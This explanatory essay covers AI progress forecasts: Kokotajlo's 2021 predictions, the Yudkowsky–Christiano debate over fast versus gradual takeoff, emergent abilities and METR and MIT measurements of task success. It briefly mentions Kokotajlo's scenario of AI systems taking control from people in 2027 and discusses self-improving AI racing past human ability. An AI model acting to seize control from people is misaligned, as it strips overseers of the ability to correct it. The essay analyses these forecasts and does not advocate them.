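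So the prediction was wrong about the mid-2020s. Waymo has mostly avoided the choice between giant models and endless crashes by limiting where its cars drive and expanding that territory gradually. In late October it announced nearly 250 more square miles across five areas (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). In 2021, a reader who answered the essay with a list of predictions came closer than Kokotajlo. The reader wrote that better computer vision would help self-driving by 2025 but wouldn't make it work everywhere in the United States, because there are so many kinds of rare situation on the road.

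Kokotajlo's point about money has held up better. *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reported that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo took in $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 and lost $2.05 billion. The division has other businesses, so the loss isn't all Waymo's. But nearly half of the miles that Waymo's cars drive in California have no passenger in them, and Waymo gave 15 million rides in 2025, about one for every 900 Uber trips.

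Drone delivery is further behind but already in use. Walmart says it has made more than two million drone deliveries, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Walmart is bringing drone delivery to more communities*. Wing, which flies for Walmart, claims to make thousands of home deliveries a day, according to CBS News' *Walmart expanding drone delivery service into Denver and Seattle markets*. Zipline, another Walmart drone operator, ran 21 Walmart sites in Texas and Arkansas in November 2026 and planned 300 more, according to Daily Voice's *Walmart Increasing Drone Deliveries To Hundreds Of New Locations* (2026).

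In the interview, Collier suggested that people who expect fast AI progress tend to underestimate how long things take in the physical world. Kokotajlo answered that he had also predicted no self-driving cars. Self-driving cars now carry passengers, so this is a weak defence, but it doesn't prove Collier right either. Kokotajlo's errors about the physical world went in both directions, since he was too optimistic about factories and too pessimistic about cars. These errors are also of little use for predicting progress on laundry, because a car needs to avoid touching things, while a robot folding a shirt has to handle it.

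### How much one good forecast proves

Collier asked Kokotajlo how much his record should increase her general trust in him, and he said "certainly not zero, but not infinite either".

One worry is that people remember only the story that happened to come true. If a hundred people each write a story about the future and each has a 2% chance of matching events by luck, there is an 87% chance that at least one will match. This worry is weaker here than for stock-market tips, because very few people wrote anything as detailed in 2021. Kokotajlo even challenged future critics to produce a story of their own written that year. The reader who was right about self-driving had spent half an hour on a shorter list of predictions. That reader correctly predicted that public models would answer nearly all high-school exam questions by 2025, but also that the best models of 2024 would solve only about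 40% of the problems in MATH, a collection of competition questions. A Google model passed 50% in 2022.

The 19 correct predictions aren't independent, either. Once Kokotajlo had guessed that people would love chatbots, the hype, start-ups and revenue were much easier to guess. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, made a related complaint about his later scenario, AI 2027. It said a story is hard to score because nobody can measure how many of its details were right, or how close they were.

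Asking many people the same precise questions in advance would be fairer. AI Digest did this in a survey for 2025, which Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* discusses. About half of the questions were about test scores related to AI research, and the rest were about effects such as revenue and cyberattacks. Readers can use a survey like this to check whether a forecaster with a good score did better than everyone else or whether the questions were easy.

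Kokotajlo remembers people at OpenAI and Anthropic telling him in 2021 that the essay seemed about right. Their agreement makes the essay less of a personal feat but supports its reasoning. If several people who knew the technology well found the same order plausible, its match with events is less likely to be luck, though he does credit luck for the exact years.

How much the match should change anyone's mind depends on which views they are comparing. For two rival views $A$ and $B$ and some evidence $E$, Bayes' rule is

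$$\frac{P(A\mid E)}{P(B\mid E)}=\frac{P(E\mid A)}{P(E\mid B)}\times\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

Let $A$ be the view that conversation comes first because developers build errand-running out of it, and $B$ the older view that machines will master routine tasks first and learn to talk and argue last. Suppose that in 2021 someone thought $B$ was four times as likely as $A$, and that events had a 30% chance of matching the essay this well if $A$ was true and a 3% chance if $B$ was. The match then multiplies the odds on $A$ by ten, from 1:4 to 10:4, which is a probability of 71%. These numbers are invented, but most reasonable choices would make that person much more confident in $A$.

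The same evidence is much weaker on whether abilities arrive gradually or suddenly. Someone who expected errands to improve a little with every model could have written nearly the same essay as someone who expected them to fail for years and then start working within a few months. The impressive but undependable systems in Kokotajlo's 2024 fit the gradual view somewhat better. But the story moves in steps of a year, which is too coarse to distinguish an eighteen-month climb from a three-month jump.

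The graded years also leave out what Kokotajlo thought in 2021 was the natural continuation of his story, in which AI systems take control from people in 2027. He stopped at 2026 because he found that part difficult to write and wanted to publish the rest. A good record on chatbots and shopping is some reason to take his later forecasts seriously. But those forecasts depend on several further changes in the technology, and he told Collier that this probably makes them harder to get right.

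## The case for sudden arrival and the case for gradual arrival

Long before chatbots could hold a conversation, people argued about whether AI would advance suddenly or gradually. The debate was mostly about intelligence as a whole and about "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A "fast" or "hard" takeoff lasts months at most, while a "slow" or "soft" one lasts years, with society changing along the way.

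Neither side said much about sonnets or shopping, but their theories make different predictions about both. If abilities arrive suddenly, an assistant that fails at nearly every task may come just before one that succeeds at almost all of them, whereas gradual progress should produce a long series of mediocre assistants in between.

### The village idiot and Einstein

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped found what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the best-known argument for a jump. In lectures, he drew a line from "Village Idiot" to "Einstein", which is roughly how people rank each other. He then drew a longer line. In his May 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*, the mouse, the chimp, the village idiot and Einstein are all near the left end of this longer line, which continues far to the right.

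Yudkowsky's diagram showed the distance between brain designs. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and may differ only by some "engine tweaks". A chimp's brain is much further from either, and a chimp couldn't tell the two men apart. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram in 2006 and disagreed, because he thought Einstein should be far to the right.

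The essay contains no timetable. Inferring a short time from a short distance requires assuming that AI moves along the line at a steady pace or speeds up. Suppose the stretch from the first computers to the village idiot is 100 units long and takes 70 years, and the stretch from there to Einstein is one unit. At a steady pace, AI crosses the second stretch in about eight months.

In a book chapter on AI and global risk, Yudkowsky (2006) imagined AI slowly passing the intelligence of a mouse and then a chimp, while people kept calling it dumb because it couldn't speak fluently or write a scientific paper. The AI then crossed the whole range of human intelligence in about a month. He didn't think this exact scenario was plausible, because he expected AI that could improve itself to speed up rather than advance slowly. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, who argued for gradual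 arrival, Yudkowsky said that by "fast" he meant weeks or hours, not years or decades.

### Yudkowsky's concession

In 2025 a user of X wrote that the last few years had shown the chart with the tiny gap to be completely wrong. Yudkowsky replied that he had underestimated the distance, "at least partially out of youthful idealism". In his defense, he said that the stretch in question was less than 7% of AI's 75-year journey, or about five years, and that AI had arguably reached the village idiot only with GPT-4o or o1, which OpenAI released in 2024.

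Readers on LessWrong then argued about what he had taken back. Some said the essay's main point was the huge range of possible intelligence above Einstein's, which nothing chatbots had done could refute. Yudkowsky joined the discussion and confirmed that he was conceding a different point, that he had been wrong about how long it would take to get from "apparently a village idiot" to "apparently Einstein".

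How wrong he was depends on which model counts as the village idiot. The crossing had already lasted five years when he conceded if it began with GPT-3, or a little over one if it began with GPT-4o. Both are far longer than a month but short compared with 75 years, and some readers defended the chart on that ground. His "weeks or hours" also described AI that rebuilds itself, and the chatbots of those years weren't doing that without people.

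His claim about design has held up better than the implied timetable. GPT-3 had almost the same design as GPT-2, and OpenAI mostly made it bigger and trained it on more text. Yet Gwern found far more of its poems worth keeping than GPT-2's. A small difference in design produced a large difference in ability, as the essay would suggest. But OpenAI still needed more than a year and many chips to build GPT-3, so a more capable model may not follow quickly even when its design is similar.

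Another problem is that the chart has only one line. Claude Opus 5 can write a sonnet in seconds, but it failed half of its attempts at the travel-booking tasks that Li and colleagues set. It is hard to say where such a system belongs on the line, or when it passed the village idiot's position.

Some of the chart's defenders say language models are crossing the human range slowly because of how developers make them. Pre-training can take a network from random output to ordinary human writing within months, because the internet is full of ordinary writing to imitate. Brilliant writing is much scarcer, so progress should slow once a model has caught up with the average. A system that learned in some other way might still cross the human range quickly. The imitation argument explains why fluency came so quickly, but it also predicts a later slowdown, and critics replied that measured progress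 had shown no clear sign of one.

### Small steps and separate skills

Brian Tomasik, a writer concerned mainly with preventing suffering, at first agreed with Yudkowsky. He changed his mind in 2014 after a friend argued that computing power severely limits human-level minds. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, he wrote that "almost all AI innovations historically have moved in tiny steps", and he expected this to continue, though he didn't rule out a hard takeoff.

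One of Tomasik's reasons for expecting gradual arrival is that a brilliant idea isn't enough. Theorists have described an ideal learning program, called AIXI(tl), but it would need an astronomical amount of computing to run. Useful systems therefore depend on hardware and on approximations, which people improve bit by bit. In Tomasik's experience with machine learning, the data mattered more than the choice of algorithm, and using more data also takes more hardware. He guessed that even human intelligence evolved gradually, since no child was vastly cleverer than its parents.

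Hardware may improve steadily while spending doesn't, which weakens the case for gradual arrival. GPT-3 was 116 times the size of the largest GPT-2. A company that can afford to skip the sizes in between can give its users a sudden jump in ability, even if every underlying technology is improving slowly.

Hanson's argument is about how many things an AI has to learn. In a passage that Tomasik quotes, he recalled that in nine years as an AI researcher he never saw the choice between reasonable overall designs make a huge difference. Getting lots of details right mattered more. To be much better at learning than everyone else, a project would have to be better at "hundreds of specific kinds of learning", which is very hard for a small team.

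In the 2008 debate, Hanson also imagined a company called UberTool that planned to suddenly dominate most of the world's industries. He asked what would convince an investor that it had even a tiny chance. Yudkowsky replied that the company would have to be doing something in the same class as the invention of animal or human brains. He expected AI to meet that standard.

If Hanson is right about the hundreds of kinds of learning, general ability rises smoothly even when each skill arrives suddenly. Suppose an office assistant needs 100 separate skills, and each one goes from useless to perfect overnight, at a random date within ten years. The assistant would then master about ten more skills a year, but someone who only needs help with refunds would still see a sudden jump.

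Language models have fit this view poorly, because one training run on text improved translation, verse, code and small talk together. In Li and colleagues' tests, Claude's scores also rose in all five lines of business between Opus 4.6 and Opus 5. But they rose far more in car insurance than in retail, which suggests that some of what the model needed was specific to the job.

### Weaker versions come first

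Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, took over as the main defender of the gradual view. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argued that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to make than the thing itself, so somebody will build the worse version first. If very good AI is already worth a fortune, it will have changed the world before anyone builds incredibly good AI. He thought the gap between the two would probably be years, rather than months or decades.

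Christiano turned this into a test. He expects world output to double over a complete four-year period before it doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years means growing by 19% a year. At 3% a year, which is closer to normal, doubling takes 23 years, so even the slow takeoff would be faster than anything in economic history. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

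The word "slow" confuses people, because continuous change can also be very fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares it to Mount Everest, whose face is steep even though each point is only slightly higher or lower than the point a millimetre away. The researcher Tom Davidson, whose work the post discusses, expected AI to go from doing 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to doing all of them in about three years.

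Christiano's argument implies that, for errands, an assistant that can book simple trips will come before one that can book any trip, and that people will pay for the simpler one. That is gradual arrival by the definitions used here, though the whole transition could take as little as three years.

### Yudkowsky's reply to Christiano

In September 2021, Yudkowsky went through Christiano's essay passage by passage in an online chat, and then the two argued about it (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). They agreed on more than it might seem. Yudkowsky accepted that there is nearly always a weaker version, but denied that it has to matter.

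His example was the first nuclear reactor, which physicists built in a squash court in Chicago in 1942. There was a pile that was almost able to sustain a chain reaction, he wrote, and it existed one hour earlier. The arithmetic shows why the hour made such a difference. Let $k$ be the average number of new neutrons that each neutron sets free. While $k$ is below 1, a single neutron leads to this many in total:

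$$1+k+k^2+k^3+\dots=\frac{1}{1-k}$$

That is 10 neutrons when $k$ is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99 and 1,000 when it is 0.999. When $k$ reaches 1, the sum has no limit. The builders raised $k$ smoothly by adding layers of graphite and uranium, but the pile went from producing almost no power to being able to sustain a reaction.

Yudkowsky gave many other examples. The Wright brothers built prototypes, but not ones that flew 80% slower than the Flyer. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, contained few new ideas but broke the trend in computer Go. Chimps have at least 95% of the human brain's "tech", but they haven't got 10% of the way to the Moon.

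Christiano's answer to the chimp comparison was that evolution never tried to make chimps useful. Developers try to make AI useful at every stage, so even their partial successes should be of some use. Yudkowsky replied that the comparison still shows what is possible. Evolution made a fairly small number of changes to an ape's brain, and the result could do nuclear physics as well as chip flint. So designs exist in which a small change unlocks many skills at once, he argued, and AI developers might stumble on one. He granted that systems such as GPT-3, which learn a huge number of shallow patterns, follow the gradual path rather more than brains did.

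He also expected regulation to keep weaker AI from having much effect. He wrote that the technology would be good enough for self-driving cars, but that the cars couldn't get on the road without approval from bureaucrats. That example now counts against his view, because Waymo got its permits one area at a time and carries paying passengers without a driver. This is the kind of partial success Christiano had in mind.

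The reactor supports Yudkowsky's argument less than it seems to. Enrico Fermi's team counted neutrons as the pile grew and worked out in advance which layer would start the reaction. The start would have seemed sudden to someone watching only for power, but it was predictable from measurements of $k$, the neutron multiplication factor.

Both men can be right about different abilities. An AI that often writes bad poems is still useful because its user can throw them away, but an AI that sometimes makes mistakes when paying bills is of little use unless somebody checks every payment, and then it may not save any time. So a long series of mediocre errand assistants could exist, as Christiano expected, without most people ever using one, and to those people the first good assistant would seem to arrive suddenly.

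The two sides disagreed about one prediction that could be checked. Yudkowsky gave AI at least a 16% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, by the end of 2025, and Christiano gave it 8%. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-level scores. By Bayes' rule, this doubles the odds on Yudkowsky's view, which is modest evidence for it. The result shows fast progress rather than a sudden jump, because a slightly worse DeepMind system had won silver the year before, one point short of gold.

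### The dispute over emergent abilities

Since 2022, the debate has drawn on data from language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extending the smaller models' scores. The paper lists dozens of cases. On a test of simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers, the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero. The version with 13 billion weights did clearly better, and the largest did better still.

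This seemed to support the sudden view. If a model ten times larger might have abilities that no smaller model had shown any sign of, developers couldn't know what they were about to build. However, Wei and colleagues warned that their scoring might be hiding gradual progress, since a test that gives no credit for nearly correct answers can't show that a model is getting closer.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) followed this up in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer, and a model gets each digit right independently with probability $p$. If it gets credit only when the whole answer is right, its expected score is $p^5$. As $p$ rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, that score rises from 3% to 33% to 77%. If it gets credit for each correct digit instead, its expected score rises from 2.5 to 4 to 4.75 digits out of five, which looks gradual.

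"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tests whether sudden jumps in ability come from the way answers are scored. Rescoring GPT-3 models' answers to sums with partial credit turned most of the jump into a gradual improvement. The smaller models also scored better than chance when given more test questions. A model that is right once in 500 tries will usually score zero on a test of 100. In BIG-Bench, a large public collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the apparent jumps came from two scoring methods. One required an exact match with the right answer, and the other gave credit only if the model ranked the right option highest. Choosing a harsh enough score also made image-recognition networks seem to gain abilities suddenly.

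This result is easy to overstate. Partial credit helps researchers anticipate new abilities, but for someone who needs a correct sum, all-or-nothing scoring is the right measure and the jump in usefulness is real. A payment of £1,250 that should have been £1,150 is still wrong, even though three of its four digits are right.

Later work found that partial credit doesn't remove every jump. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues compared models by how well they predict text instead of by size. On several tests, including one of school and university subjects, models did no better than guessing until their predictions reached a certain quality, and then their scores rose. The same threshold appeared when the researchers used scores that give partial credit.

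Developers may be able to predict some of these thresholds. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) gave small models extra training on the task in question. Weaker models then gained the ability, and the threshold shifted in a regular way with the amount of extra training. The researchers could sometimes use this pattern to predict when ordinary models trained with up to about four times as much computing power would start to succeed. The increase in computing power from GPT-2 to GPT-3 was far larger, though.

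All these studies plot ability against model size or prediction quality rather than date. A sharp rise on such a graph means a sudden arrival only if developers move through that range quickly.

### A twenty-step errand and a twenty-line poem

A 20-step errand that any mistake ruins is like the five-digit sum, but with more steps. If each step succeeds independently with probability $s$, the whole errand succeeds with probability $s^{20}$. That is 12% when each step succeeds 90% of the time, 82% at 99%, and 98% at 99.9%.

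A developer may think of a rise from 90% to 99% accuracy on single steps as polishing, but a customer who gives the assistant whole tasks sees its success rate go from one in eight to four in five.

Even though the chances of success at each step multiply together, how quickly the errand's success rate rises depends on how quickly developers reduce mistakes. When mistakes are rare, the errand's chance of success is close to $e^{-m}$, where $m$ is the average number of mistakes per errand. Success is 10% when $m$ is 2.3 and 90% when $m$ is about 0.105, so developers have to cut mistakes about 22-fold to get from one to the other, whether the errand has 20 steps or 200. If they halve the mistakes every year, this takes about four and a half years, and the ability arrives gradually, through many intermediate levels. If each new model makes a tenth as many mistakes as the last, it takes only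 one or two models, and the ability arrives suddenly.

Real errands violate the assumptions in several ways. An agent may notice the wrong item in its basket and take it out, which makes it much more likely to complete the errand. Mistakes also come in clusters. An agent might get every step right on nine errands in ten and every step wrong on the tenth because it misunderstood the request. It would get 90% of steps right on average and complete 90% of errands, rather than 12%. Opus 5 showed a milder version of this pattern in Li and colleagues' tests.

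Clustering can also hurt. If an early mistake confuses an agent about what it has already done, its later steps get worse, and testing each step separately will make the agent look better than it is.

The steps also differ in difficulty. If an agent can do 19 steps of an errand perfectly but can never get past the login page, it completes no errands until developers fix the login, and then it completes all of them. In that case the ability to complete errands really does arrive suddenly, even if everything else improved slowly. Researchers at MIT have looked for sudden and gradual gains in workplace tasks, where all of these effects occur together.

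Poems fail differently. One weak line in twenty rarely ruins a poem, and a strong line can make up for it, whereas nothing later in an errand makes up for paying the wrong person. Suppose a reader accepts a twenty-line poem with up to three weak lines:

| Chance that each step or line is good | Errand succeeds | Poem is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | under 1% | 11% |
| 80% | 1% | 41% |
| 90% | 12% | 87% |
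| 95% | 36% | 98% |
| 99% | 82% | nearly 100% |
| 99.9% | 98% | nearly 100% |

A system that gets 90% of its lines right is already a decent poet, while an agent that gets 90% of its steps right fails at most errands. The chance of producing a good poem rises from 11% to 87% as the share of weak lines falls threefold, from 30% to 10%. Raising the chance of completing an errand from 12% to 88% requires mistakes to fall about sixteenfold. If developers halve both kinds of fault every year, the improvement in poems takes about a year and a half and the improvement in errands takes four years.

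The three-line allowance is invented. A poem's lines also have to fit together, and a bad last line does more damage than a bad seventh one. If an editor rejected any poem with a weak line, the poem would follow the same curve as the errand. But most readers are less strict, and they forgive a weak line more readily than people forgive an error in their bank account.

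## What measurements of AI progress show about speed

Errands took four years to improve in that last comparison only because we assumed that developers halve their agents' mistakes every year. Researchers have measured how fast AI improves on real tasks, and two of the largest efforts seem to contradict each other. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, tests AI agents on software tasks, and its results look like evidence for surges. Researchers at MIT FutureTech asked experienced workers to judge AI's answers to ordinary job tasks, and concluded that AI is improving steadily on nearly all of them at once.

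### Measuring tasks by the time they take people

Most tests of AI are useful for only a few years. Early models get nearly everything wrong and later ones get nearly everything right, and at either extreme it is hard to tell how far apart two models are. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) wanted a scale that could cover both GPT-2 and the models of 2025, so they measured tasks by how long they take a skilled person.

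Their collection had 170 tasks. One of the shortest, picking out a shell script (a file of typed commands) from four file names, takes three seconds. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes a minute, and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another, with only examples to work from, takes 56 minutes. Making a trading simulator 30 times faster takes eight hours.

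To get these times, METR paid specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks and timed them. The researchers used more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of its successful attempts, a type of average that one very slow person distorts less than an ordinary average. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks for which they had no timings. Each AI agent then tried each task about eight times, and a program marked every attempt as a success or a failure.

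Agents succeed less often on longer tasks. For each model, METR fits an S-shaped success curve:

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^b}$$

Here $p(t)$ is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time $t$. The model's 50% horizon is $h$, because $p(h)=1/2$, and $b$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. All times are how long people take, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster.

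GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds, and o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025, had one of about 110 minutes. Between 2019 and 2025, the best horizon doubled every 207 days. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), which proposes a competing hypothesis, reports that this trend accounts for 98% of the variation in the logarithms of the horizons. A close fit doesn't guarantee that the growth will continue, because the early part of an S-shaped curve also looks exponential.

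METR (2026) published new estimates in January, using a larger collection of 228 tasks. The doubling time over the whole period was still about 196 days, but it was 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Some of this speed-up came from the choice of tasks. On the old collection, the doubling time since 2023 had been 165 days. The new collection raised GPT-5's estimated horizon by 55% and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%, so the measured growth between them was faster even though neither model had changed.

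### Where METR's scale runs out

The new collection has 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, but METR timed people on only five of them, and none takes longer than 30 hours. By February 2026, METR (2026) was already describing this larger collection as nearly saturated. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

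There are so few long tasks that a handful can change the result a lot. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, but when METR (2026) excluded the publicly available tasks, the horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on those tasks, and METR suspected Opus 4.6 was simply very good at a few of them. The usual margin of error for these estimates is about a factor of two in each direction.

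The tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length. Task length is measured by how long newcomers take. When METR compared people fixing problems in its own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. An agent with a two-hour horizon can complete half of the tasks that take a new freelancer two hours, but those tasks may take someone who knows the project only a few minutes.

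Doublings of a model's time horizon may not all represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. They found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. A model that goes from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one has therefore improved much less than one that goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly evenly, and Nguyen and Fithian didn't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

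### How long one task takes to go from rare to usual

A doubling time describes how quickly the horizon grows. Whether success on a particular task arrives gradually or suddenly also depends on the steepness $b$.

METR's formula gives the answer most easily in odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^b$$

The odds of success are 1 to 4 at 20% and 4 to 1 at 80%, which is 16 times higher. To go from 20% to 80% success on a task of fixed length, the horizon $h$ therefore has to grow by a factor of $16^{1/b} = 2^{4/b}$, or $4/b$ doublings.

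Claude Opus 4.5's results give an estimate of $b$. Its 50% horizon on METR's original tasks was 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The 50% horizon is 10.7 times as long, so $10.7^b = 4$ and $b$ is about 0.58. Success on a fixed task then rises from 20% to 80% over about 6.8 doublings of the horizon. If each doubling takes four months, close to METR's figure for models since 2023, the rise takes about 27 months.

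A model with a 27-minute horizon would complete a task that takes a person 4 hours 49 minutes one time in five, Opus 4.5 would complete it half the time, and a model with a horizon of about 52 hours would complete it four times in five. A 52-hour horizon is well beyond what METR can currently measure.

The calculation assumes that $b$ stays the same from one model to the next. The results for Opus 4.5 cast some doubt on this. Its 50% horizon was a record, but its 80% horizon was about the same as those of older models, as The Decoder pointed out, so its curve was flatter than theirs. Models may have been learning to do longer tasks without getting more reliable on short ones, or the difference may be a measurement error. METR later found a mistake that had made all its curves slightly too flat, so 0.58 is probably a little low. It also found that one shared value of $b$ predicted models'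 results on unseen tasks better than a separate value for each model, which supports using the same value for every model, though not 0.58 specifically.

The models that Kwa and colleagues tested had 80% horizons 4 to 6 times shorter than their 50% horizons, so their curves were steeper. The time from 20% to 80% success varies a lot with this ratio and with the doubling time:

| Gap between 50% and 80% horizons | Doublings needed | One doubling every 89 days | Every 4 months | Every 207 days |
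|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 4.0 | 12 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 6 times | 5.2 | 15 months | 21 months | 35 months |
| 10.7 times (Opus 4.5) | 6.8 | 20 months | 27 months | 47 months |

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a model that gives an even steeper curve. In this model, an agent has the same small chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, much like the twenty-step errand with independent steps. The 80% horizon is then about a third of the 50% horizon, and success rises from 20% to 80% in under three doublings, or about 11 months at four months each. METR has measured wider gaps between the two horizons. One likely reason is that tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty, which spreads failures over a wider range of task lengths.

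Whether such a rise counts as sudden depends on how many models come out during it. METR's newer results include 11 models that set a record on release between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Opus 4.5 in November 2025, or about one every three months. A 27-month rise therefore spans eight or nine record-setting models, and a one-year rise spans about four. On average, models gained the ability to do METR's tasks gradually but fast, and only the fastest rises in the table come close to being sudden.

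Averages can hide what happens on each task, though. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across METR's data. When a model tried one task repeatedly, it succeeded every time or failed every time in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if METR's curve gave the true chance of success on every task. Many individual tasks may therefore go from always failed to always completed between one model and the next, even while the average success rate for tasks of that length rises over two years.

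### The MIT study of job tasks

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the pattern in METR's data holds for ordinary work. In a "crashing wave", AI goes from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding on a narrow set of tasks, then does the same on slightly longer ones. In a "rising tide", its success rate goes up a little on all tasks.

The researchers started with O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people in each occupation do. GPT-4 picked out 11,768 of the 18,786 tasks as ones where a language model might save at least a tenth of a worker's time. GPT-5 then wrote realistic examples of each task, about 150 words long and containing all the information needed. Then 41 models, released between June 2023 and August 2025, wrote answers of at most 700 words.

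The raters lived in the United States and had at least six months' experience in the occupation. Each rater estimated how long the task would take a person and scored five models' answers from 1 to 9, without knowing that AI had written them. A 7 means that a manager could use the answer without changes, an 8 means that it matched an average worker's, and a 9 means that it was better. The results so far cover 6,648 tasks and 60,845 ratings.

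Raters gave 60% of the answers at least a 7 and 27% a 9. The share of usable answers was only 6.6 percentage points lower for tasks ten times as long. The fitted curve falls from about 63% for one-hour tasks to 57% for ten-hour tasks, while Opus 4.5's curve on METR's tasks falls from 71% to 39% over the same range.

Models also improved over time by similar amounts on short and long tasks. On tasks of about an hour and a half, the best models gave usable answers 60% of the time in spring 2024 and 70% of the time in summer 2025. Models that were larger but no newer did better mainly on short tasks, so something besides size was helping with the long ones.

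Mertens and colleagues found that the length of task the best models could do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, which makes progress look faster than in METR's results. This is mostly because success hardly falls with task length in their data, so a small improvement greatly increases the length at which the success rate crosses 60%. If success did not fall with length at all, a tiny improvement that took the rate past 60% would increase that length from zero to infinity. The researchers therefore prefer to track the success rate itself.

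In their data, the logarithm of the best models' odds of success rose by 0.411 a year. Going from odds of 1 to 4 to odds of 4 to 1 takes a rise of $\ln 16$, or 2.77, so success on a fixed task would take about 6.7 years to go from 20% to 80%. The earlier formula, $4/b$, gives the same answer. With $b$ at about 0.13, the rise takes about 30 doublings of 2.7 months each, or about 81 months. In the Opus 4.5 example, the same rise on METR's tasks took roughly a third of that time.

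This pace is slow only by comparison, since 6.7 years is a short time in the history of work. If the trend continues, Mertens and colleagues expect AI to give usable answers on 88% to 97% of these tasks by 2030. They treat this as an upper bound because the growth in computing power behind recent progress may slow. Near-perfect answers would take several more years.

### Why the two curves look so different

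A summary of the research, MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view about how AI capabilities could overtake* (2026), presents METR's results as AI going from succeeding "almost never to almost always in just a few years". This fairly describes METR's curves, but a few years is long enough for many intermediate models to appear. Both sets of averages are gradual by the definition used here. They differ in how steeply success falls as tasks get longer and how quickly it rises on a given task.

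Mertens and colleagues checked several explanations for the difference. METR has many tasks that take only seconds, on which nearly every recent model succeeds. These might have made its curve look steeper, but leaving out the shortest ones barely changed the slope. The MIT raters might also have misjudged how long tasks take, which would flatten their curve. But to produce the whole difference, a typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5. When METR checked its own researchers' estimates, 80% were within a factor of four of the true time, so their typical error was much smaller.

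The subject of the work doesn't explain the difference between the MIT and METR results either. In the MIT data, tasks from computing and mathematical jobs had almost the same flat slope as the rest. If software were the reason, their slope should have been closer to METR's.

The most likely explanation is that the studies require different kinds of performance. In the MIT study, a model writes one answer with all the information in front of it, and a person decides whether it is good enough. A two-page plan can still be useful if one paragraph is clumsy. METR's agents have to take many actions, find information they weren't given, and produce something that passes an automated test, so a single bug can undo hours of good work. This explanation fits the MIT study's theory, in which tasks with many interdependent steps produce a steep curve.

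Li and colleagues' office tests support this explanation. They used work as ordinary as the MIT study's but marked it the way METR does, by whether the agents changed records correctly. Claude improved sharply on the car insurance tasks in the roughly half a year between Opus 4.6 and Opus 5, a faster rise than in any row of the table above.

Human raters can be stricter than automatic tests. METR found that agents did substantially worse when people assessed their software as a whole than when automatic tests did. Human judgement also adds noise, which might explain some of the MIT result. Suppose that raters wrongly accept a fifth of the bad answers and wrongly reject a fifth of the good ones. A true success rate of 90% would then look like 74%, and one of 30% would look like 38%. Errors on this scale would shrink the 32-point fall in Opus 4.5's curve to 19 points. That is still three times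 the fall the MIT study found, so noise probably doesn't explain most of the difference.

The two studies therefore seem consistent with each other but cover different tasks. The MIT results are the better guide to advice, plans and letters, and METR's are the better guide to work that an agent has to complete from start to finish. Neither study covers housework. In the MIT study's category for building and grounds cleaning, 67% of answers were usable, but the models only wrote about the work. The level of success depends just as much on the choice of tasks, since AI was failing at more than 95% of remote freelance projects, according to MIT FutureTech's summary.

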